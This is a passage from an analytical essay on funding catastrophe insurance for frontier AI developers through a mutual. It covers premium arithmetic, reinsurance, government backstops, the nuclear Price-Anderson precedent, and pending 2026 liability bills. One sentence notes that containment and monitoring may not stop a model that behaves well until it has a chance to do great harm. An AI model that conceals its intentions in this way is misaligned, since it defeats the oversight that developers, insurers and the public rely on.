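Suppose five developers form a mutual and each buys $2 billion of cover. Under Atkinson's rule of three to four times the maximum line, they would need to pay $6 billion to $8 billion, far more than the price insurers quoted to Trout.

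| | Atkinson's rule | At 6–10% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's yearly premium | $1.2–1.6 billion | $120–200 million |
| Total from five members | $6–8 billion | $0.6–1 billion |
| Premiums as a multiple of the maximum line | 3–4 | 0.3–0.5 |

Even the young Boston company of 1851 collected premiums equal to 1.1 times the most it would insure on a single risk. The quoted price was also for much smaller policies, so outside insurers might charge more for $2 billion of coverage.

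The gap comes mainly from the small number of members. If every member has the maximum cover and pays a rate *r*, the mutual needs *k*/*r* members for its premiums to reach *k* times that maximum. At the mills' rate of 1 per cent, Atkinson's rule required 300 to 400 members. At 6 to 10 per cent, it requires 30 to 67, which is several times the number of frontier developers.

The mutual could keep unspent premiums as a reserve instead of returning them. Leaving aside expenses, it would take 24 to 40 months to save $2 billion. If each member has a 1 per cent chance a year of a full claim, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such claim before the reserve reaches $2 billion is about 10 to 15 per cent.

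Assessments on members could cover such an early claim. A $2 billion loss in the first year would leave the mutual $1 billion to $1.4 billion short. If the member responsible was bankrupt, each of the other four would owe $250 million to $350 million. A developer with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue could pay this much, but smaller ones might struggle.

If the mutual could assess members for up to five times their premiums, as the Boston company once could, it could raise $3.6 billion to $6 billion in all, enough to pay one full claim but not five. If a shared cause made every member liable at once, victims would receive 36 to 60 cents for each dollar of cover, and less if any member could not pay its assessment.

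Reinsurance would bring in money from outside the industry. If reinsurers took $500 million of each member's cover at the same rate, they would receive a quarter of the premiums, and the most the mutual could lose on one member would fall to $1.5 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These investors would find the risk as hard to judge as insurers do.

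The government could take the losses above whatever the mutual and its reinsurers can pay. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) gives the example of American terrorism insurance, where a federal programme shares extreme losses up to a total of $100 billion a year. Taxpayers would then bear the risks that members have least reason to prevent. A government that guaranteed payment would need to set its own safety rules or charge for the guarantee.

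Even a fully funded $2 billion policy would cover less than 2% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman puts at $125 billion. Weil accepts that insurers would have too little at stake in the most extreme disasters to price them properly. He would make them disclose their risk assessments and would keep public oversight of those dangers. But he argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as containing models during tests and monitoring what agents do, also make the worst disasters less likely. This seems right for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but less certain for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do great harm.

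### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is a closer precedent than the mills for losses of this size. Trout writes that in the industry's early years, operators could not insure their plants until the government stepped in. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires American operators to carry liability insurance. Reddy, in an essay on how insurance improved nuclear safety, explains that they must buy as much as private insurers will sell. If an accident costs more than this, every operator owes a further payment, whichever plant caused it. The government stands behind losses that exceed the industry's share.

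These payments resemble the factory mutuals' assessments, except that operators can't avoid them by declining to join. They also resemble Friedman's plan. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 prompted the industry to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Reddy believes the payments also contributed, because operators realized that they could have to pay for one another's negligence. Staff on loan from other operators join the inspections, and Trout thinks AI developers could similarly lend engineers to their mutual.

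Nuclear operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which both Trout and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cite as a model. But like the factory mutuals, it mainly covers its members' own losses, including damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Insurance against harm to the public comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that inspects plants with its own engineers and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Nuclear power therefore supports the case for inspection by a specialist insurer, as Hartford Steam Boiler's record does, but gives less support to the idea that an industry will form a mutual to pay for harm to outsiders.

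A federal regulator also licenses reactors and can shut them down, so an operator that ignored its insurer's engineers or visiting peers might soon have had to answer to the regulator. Unlike AI developers, most American operators once had a local monopoly on electricity, so they did not lose customers to rivals when they closed a plant for repairs.

Reddy adds that reactor designs changed slowly, and that investigators can usually trace harm to a reactor. If someone used advice from an AI model to make a biological weapon, a court might struggle to decide how much the model contributed. Strict liability would not solve this, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

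### Who would start it

Allen and his associates already paid for fire insurance, and a mutual offered them the same protection for less. AI developers buy almost no insurance against catastrophes, so a mutual would add $120 million to $200 million a year to each developer's costs. The richest could pay a $2 billion claim themselves, and as Weil points out, a poorer developer has little incentive to insure against debts that bankruptcy would cancel.

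Shipowners joined their mutual insurance clubs after a law made them liable. Requiring AI developers to insure would achieve little without a similar change in their liability, because an insurer that expects no claims has no reason to ask for safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if developers don't have to pay for the harm they cause, premiums will not reflect the risk, even if the state makes them insure.

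American law has not yet settled how far developers are liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. But legal experts told her that few precedents show who must pay when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be. Schwarcz and Wolff report that California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest premium above.

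Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would make developers easier to sue:

- The draft SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
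- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would impose strict liability for disasters such as those that kill 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

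The Senate draft could cause the problem Trout describes, because courts usually treat a breach of a duty of care as negligence. The model bill avoids this problem and would make developers who contributed to the same AI model jointly liable, but it does not require them to buy insurance.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving developers a reason to pool their risks, but it would not put them in the mill owners' position. Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other federal bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, but mention no duty to insure in any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which accompanied the sponsors' outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but not insurance. None of the three bills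 is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

Trout's threat of a compulsory pool would put developers in a situation closer to Allen's by giving them an expensive premium to escape. Suppose the pool charges each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a $2 billion claim that year. Claims then average $20 million per developer, and the insurers keep the rest for expenses, profit and the risk they bear. A mutual could charge the same and eventually return most of it, saving each member $100 million to $180 million a year on average, before expenses. If the chance of a claim were 6 per cent, claims would average $120 million, and a developer the pool charged $120 million would save nothing by joining a mutual.

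The FRONTIER Act, which Congress is considering, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside auditors, and Weil writes that an amendment could link these audits to insurance. He objects to auditors whom developers choose and pay, because such auditors have a reason to be lenient and lose little if they approve an unsafe company. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who stood to lose money if its judgements were wrong.

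Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore have regular outside inspections before they have a mutual, whereas the mill owners had mutuals for decades before quarterly inspections began.
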